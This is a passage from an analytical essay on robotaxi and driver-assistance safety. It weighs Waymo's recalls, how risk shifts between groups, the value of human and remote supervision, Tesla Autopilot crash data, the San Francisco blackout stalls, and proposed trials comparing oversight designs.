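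So somebody who cares only about the total could still support the freeway ban, at least until Waymo has better evidence, but should oppose extending it to city streets. A longer ban could lead to many more deaths by slowing the whole industry, but an avoidable death could slow the industry too. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, little more than a year after the accident in San Francisco.

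### Whether recurrence shows a failure to learn

If a company can't eliminate a failure it knows about, there is less reason to trust it with failures nobody has seen yet. The freeway incidents give this argument some support. Waymo's recalls list 13 incidents in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November, so the June update did not obviously help. If the cars drove the same distance on freeways in both periods, the second count would have had to be 4 or lower to show a clear improvement. But Waymo has not published its freeway miles, and if the cars drove three times as far in the second period, the incident rate per mile fell by more than 70 per cent.

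A second failure with the same cause means that the repair did not work, while a new cause suggests that the category is wider than the engineers thought and may need a more general remedy, such as enabling the car to recognise that it is in a closed lane and leave, however it got there. Waymo's school-bus violations had more than one cause. In at least one case, according to Wilson, a remote assistant in Michigan misidentified the bus. No change to the driving software's predictions would have prevented that error.

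It is also unclear whether a fleet should count as one driver or as thousands. A person caught passing stopped school buses 23 times would lose their licence, even with an otherwise clean record. But Waymo's Austin cars had driven 21.1 million miles by the end of June 2026, about as far as 1,560 average American drivers travel in a year. Even if only a fifth of those miles fell in the months when the district counted its 23 violations, that is one violation in about 14 years of ordinary driving. US state directors of school transport estimate that human drivers pass buses illegally around 40 million times a year, or about once for every six licensed drivers. The comparison is crude, because robotaxis also work at night and the national estimate comes from bus drivers' counts on a single day. Still, for the distance they drove, Waymo's cars may well have passed stopped school buses less often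 than human drivers do, even though these violations led to the recall.

Koopman's side can fairly answer that a risk is easier to call unreasonable when it takes little effort to remove, even if it is smaller than the risk from human drivers. People pass school buses for thousands of separate reasons, whereas Waymo could remove one cause from every car in less than two weeks.

### Who bears the risk

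A total can also fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers on a stretch of freeway kill 90 vehicle occupants and 10 road workers over some long period, and driverless cars would kill 5 occupants and 15 workers. Deaths fall by 80 per cent, but the workers' risk rises by half. The passengers chose the ride and got the benefit, while the workers face the added risk just by doing their jobs. People who judge by totals can reply that road workers also travel by car and cross streets, so most of them might gain overall, but that doesn't help a worker who seldom travels.

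Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians as a group. The figures don't separate out road workers or children getting off a bus. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, but one injury is not enough to estimate a rate. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

The dispute is fairly narrow in most of these cases because regulators have an option between leaving the fleet as it is and banning it. They can keep the cars out of one kind of place until a repair works. Judged by totals, that is the better choice whenever the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. The two views still conflict when a failure has no quick repair and a restriction would cause more harm than it prevents. People who judge by totals would then let the cars drive, but Koopman's constraints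 would not allow it.

### Findings that would change minds

People who rely on totals should change their view of Waymo's freeway service if its cars do more harm per freeway mile than human drivers when closed lanes are included. They should also worry if reconstructions show that even a few of the 24 incidents came close to killing someone. Waymo has the sensor recordings, so engineers could replay each incident in a simulator with the workers standing in slightly different places.

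Critics who stress recurrence should soften their criticism if the failure rate per encounter has dropped sharply since each update. NHTSA could use its query to establish this for school buses if Waymo reports how many stopped buses its cars met under each software version. Suppose the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000 before an update. After it, 30,000 encounters without a violation would show at least a tenfold improvement. If separate injury rates for road workers and schoolchildren were lower than with human drivers, that would remove much of the objection that risk has shifted to these groups. If violations continue at the old rate and for the old reason, Waymo's overall record will be a poor defence of its repairs, though still a good reason to keep the rest of its service running.

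## Does human supervision add safety?

Waymo employs remote assistants to help its cars when they are unsure, but an assistant's mistake contributed to at least one case in which a car illegally passed a school bus. Supporters of human supervision see the supervisor as the last safeguard when a learned controller fails. NetChoice, an industry group, says local branches of the Teamsters, a US transport union, have backed laws that would require a human driver in self-driving taxis. It opposes such laws and compares them to making a company seat a typist beside every computer.

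In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an older argument against relying on a supervisor. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope. But people are bad at watching for more than about half an hour when little happens. Their skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when the task demands unusual skill. Psychologists now call the tendency to stop checking a machine that has worked well so far *automation complacency*. If Bainbridge is right, supervisors become less reliable as the machine improves, because they have less to do and get less practice at taking over.

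### When a supervisor helps and when one does harm

Let $p$ be the probability that the machine fails dangerously on a trip, $m$ the probability that the supervisor misses such a failure, and $q$ the probability that the supervisor causes harm by intervening when the machine was doing fine. For small probabilities,

$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,m + q$$

Suppose the machine fails once in 10,000 trips and the supervisor misses one failure in ten. If the supervisor never intervenes wrongly, harm falls from 10 in 100,000 trips to 1 in 100,000. If the supervisor also causes harm by intervening once in 50,000 trips, the total rises to 3 in 100,000, which is still much better than no supervision. Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it fails once in a million trips, and the supervisor, with almost nothing to do, misses half the failures.

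| Harm per million trips | No supervisor | Missed failures | Wrong interventions | Total with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Improved machine | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

The supervisor now causes nearly all the harm, and the improved machine would be about 20 times safer alone. In general, supervision helps only if $q < p(1-m)$. With these interventions and a supervisor who misses half the failures, supervision helps only if the machine fails more than once in 25,000 trips.

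The example keeps $q$ fixed, which may be unfair to supervisors. Somebody who trusts a good machine may also interfere less often.

It also assumes that the machine and the supervisor fail independently. Suppose one trip in 100 takes place in thick fog, and half of the early machine's failures happen on those trips. The supervisor misses 80 per cent of failures in fog and 10 per cent otherwise. Averaged over all trips, the miss rate is 10.7 per cent, so an engineer who multiplies the two rates expects about 11 missed failures per million trips. The real number is

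$$50 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.1 = 45$$

because the fog that blinds the machine also blinds the person.

### Test drivers who prevented collisions

The best evidence for supervision comes from Waymo's test drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, the researchers simulated what the car's software would have done from that moment. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, a second model predicted how that person would have reacted.

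The cars had 20 contacts on the road, some as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulator predicted 27 more if the operators had not intervened. The operators therefore prevented 27 of 47 contacts (57 per cent) and made two others milder, so they improved the outcome in 62 per cent of cases. In one case, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the software would have braked from 44 to 31 mph without avoiding the collision. Of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag, operators prevented five or made them milder.

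More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers would have ended without contact even if the operator had not intervened, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. Many were probably routine. If one in a thousand had caused a collision, operators would have caused as many collisions as they prevented. That does not seem to have happened, since in at least 14 of the 20 contacts on the road, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually when it had stopped or was slowing gradually.

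The result doesn't carry over easily to other supervisors. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect these operators to do better than ordinary drivers. All the contacts were minor and happened on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, so the study gives little evidence about deaths. The simulator also predicts only one reaction for each road user, even though a real driver might have been distracted.

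Waymo's software has improved since 2019, which makes a supervisor harder to justify. Up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. A supervisor who prevented half of those crashes would have to cause fewer than one per three million miles to make the cars safer. Average human drivers on the same streets have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles, but a supervisor would control the car only occasionally, so this rate doesn't show whether a supervisor would prevent more crashes than they caused.

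### Drivers who reacted too late

Ordinary drivers vary a great deal in how fast they take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph. When the car asked them to resume control and nothing was urgent, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control, so a designer can't plan for the average driver alone. These figures don't show how drivers would behave in an emergency, because people respond faster when they see danger.

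A trained operator can also fail completely. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* reports that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, in which time the car travelled 35 centimetres at 39 mph.

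The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for not adequately addressing their complacency. Uber had prevented its software from braking hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to brake instead. Human supervision can therefore make the machine itself less safe if engineers leave out a safeguard because they expect the supervisor to do its job.

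There is much more data on Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. That total can be misleading because it includes 377 crashes that investigators set aside.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
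|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully in use | 81 | 7 |

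The 211 frontal crashes bear most directly on supervision. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for at least ten in 19. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had nevertheless passed the checks that Tesla then used to make sure they were engaged.

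In the accidental switch-offs, a driver trying to help steer turned the wheel hard enough to disable the automatic steering. The cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override. In a more extreme case in Texas, the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

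These records show how supervision fails, but not how often, because they leave out drivers who took over in time and avoided a crash. Tesla also learns mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Nobody can therefore tell from these records whether Autopilot with a driver is safer than either alone.

### What the Autopilot recall changed

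In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about two million, and sent them a software update meant to keep drivers more engaged. When NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and opened a query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update in the three main categories: frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental switch-offs. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that in the agency's tests with the camera covered, the warnings started no differently after the update than before.

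Twenty crashes in about four months is a lower rate than the 216 NHTSA counted in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023. But some reports may have been missing when the agency opened the query, and neither count includes the miles driven on Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026. That figure does not show whether their drivers pay more attention, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of its query.

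### The San Francisco blackout

A supervisor can work remotely. Waymo's cars can request guidance from a remote assistant, and one assistant can serve many cars because few of them need help at any moment. On 20 December 2025, however, hundreds of cars needed help at once.

That day a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some signals, though, the cars sent requests for a human assistant to confirm their choice. The requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer, so cars waited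 in junctions and traffic lanes.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts mention more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a car that stopped twice would count twice in the officials' figure. People had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

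The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The disruption lasted into the next day. In January the company told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

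### Why the requests piled up

Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company has not published how often cars ask for help or how long assistants take to answer, so the rates in this example are invented.

Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, which makes an average of 50 requests a minute. Because the requests have unrelated causes, the number usually stays close to 50 (its standard deviation is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$) and practically never reaches 140, so 70 assistants seem to be more than enough.

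Then the signals go dark, and 800 cars each start asking after every four minutes of driving. Leaving other cities aside, that is 200 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 60 a minute. It stops growing eventually because a waiting car sends no new requests. If $Q$ cars are standing still, the other $800 - Q$ send requests at the rate the assistants can answer them:

$$\frac{800 - Q}{4} = 140 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; Q = 240$$

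Each car then stands for $240/140 \approx 1.7$ minutes, which is a nuisance but not a disaster.

However, stalled cars make the remaining problems harder to solve. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. An assistant may then have to free one car before another can move. If this raises the time per answer to two minutes, the assistants can handle only 35 requests a minute. In that case, 660 of the 800 cars are standing still, each for about 19 minutes. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

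Reducing requests would help more than adding staff. To keep up with 200 requests a minute at two minutes each, Waymo would need at least 400 assistants, and most of them would be idle on ordinary days. But if each car sent only one request every 30 minutes, the existing 70 could keep up even with slow answers. Waymo's main fix aims to reduce requests. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it updated the software so that cars receive information about regional outages and can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system for prioritizing urgent problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many assistants they had added or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

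Fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch a bad decision, so the update may raise the risk at each junction. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not published how many of them an assistant confirmed. A small outage would be a poor test of the fix, because Waymo says the old procedure also worked in those.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Bainbridge wrote about operators watching machines. Some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and their methods do not depend on any one person staying alert. After the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in systems that are complex enough. Partly in reply, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. In his note on robust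 human organisations, Dietterich lists five habits that they found in these *high-reliability organisations*:

1. They expect kinds of failure that they have not yet seen, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
2. They keep people with varied expertise, so that somebody may question the obvious explanation.
3. A small group always watches the whole operation and checks that known causes explain what it is doing.
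4. Teams practise improvising together when something surprising happens.
5. Anyone can stop the work, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed reporting path.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work in this way. His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but also had 2,451 false alarms. A team with time to check each match could handle that many false alarms, but an officer wearing a camera and facing someone who may be armed could not.

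By this test, a Tesla owner is more like the officer, alone and with seconds to decide, while Waymo's operators in 2019 had an organisation that selected, trained and watched them. Uber's operator also worked for a company, but it did little of this. Waymo's remote staff were an organised team too, yet they were not ready for a citywide outage. A group of the third kind might have noticed early that hundreds of requests had one cause, and treated them as one problem. Dietterich also wants AI systems to model what each person is good at and send problems to the right person, which would help sort requests.

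The five habits are sensible advice, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and some organisations that had disasters may have had the same habits. The US Navy adopted the practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, but such disasters are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show much about whether the practices helped. The organisations in these studies also have large, expensive crews, which few car owners could match.

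### Designs worth comparing

Where a person must be able to take over within seconds, the evidence supports checking that the person is watching. The check has to measure attention itself, since drivers who satisfied Tesla's checks still failed to react. NHTSA found that Tesla combined weak checks with unusually permissive automation. The systems the agency tested from other makers let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed assistance automatically, which should prevent many accidental switch-offs.

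Extra remote assistance staff can cover moderate surges. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute wait, but it doesn't shorten the queue of cars waiting for assistance. Adding assistants doesn't help if the mobile network fails. Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), and in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) he argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

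Cars therefore need a fallback for when nobody answers their request for help, such as checking that a space is free, then clearing the junction and parking where they block nobody. Smith has argued for a minimum standard of this kind. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached an acceptable state. Of the remedies considered here, only this fallback would still work if every car asked for help at once and nobody could reply.

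Comparing existing fleets can't show how much a supervisor adds to safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as Uber drivers, while driverless pilot programmes reported no crashes with injuries. But companies remove the driver only when they trust the software, so the two groups differ in more than supervision.

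A simulator trial could compare ways of keeping drivers attentive. Researchers would assign people at random to no monitoring, a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera that tracks their eyes. After several hours of uneventful driving, each person would face a single unannounced failure, because a driver who has just had a fright will watch more closely. Distinguishing a 10 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent miss rate would take about 200 drivers per group. Varying the number of uneventful hours would test Bainbridge's claim directly.

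Harmful interventions that occur once in 50,000 trips are too rare for such a trial to measure. Companies that still have operators at the wheel could measure them by extending the method of Schwall and colleagues. They would replay every takeover and publish how many collisions the operator prevented and how many occurred that the software would have avoided.

To compare designs for remote assistance, a company could connect real assistants to a simulated city and turn off a third of its traffic lights. It would run the same evening with the current number of assistants, with twice as many, and with cars that clear the junction and park if nobody answers within 30 seconds. It would measure the minutes of blocked road, the longest delay to an ambulance and the number of collisions, including any that the assistants cause. The simulated mobile network should also fail in some runs.
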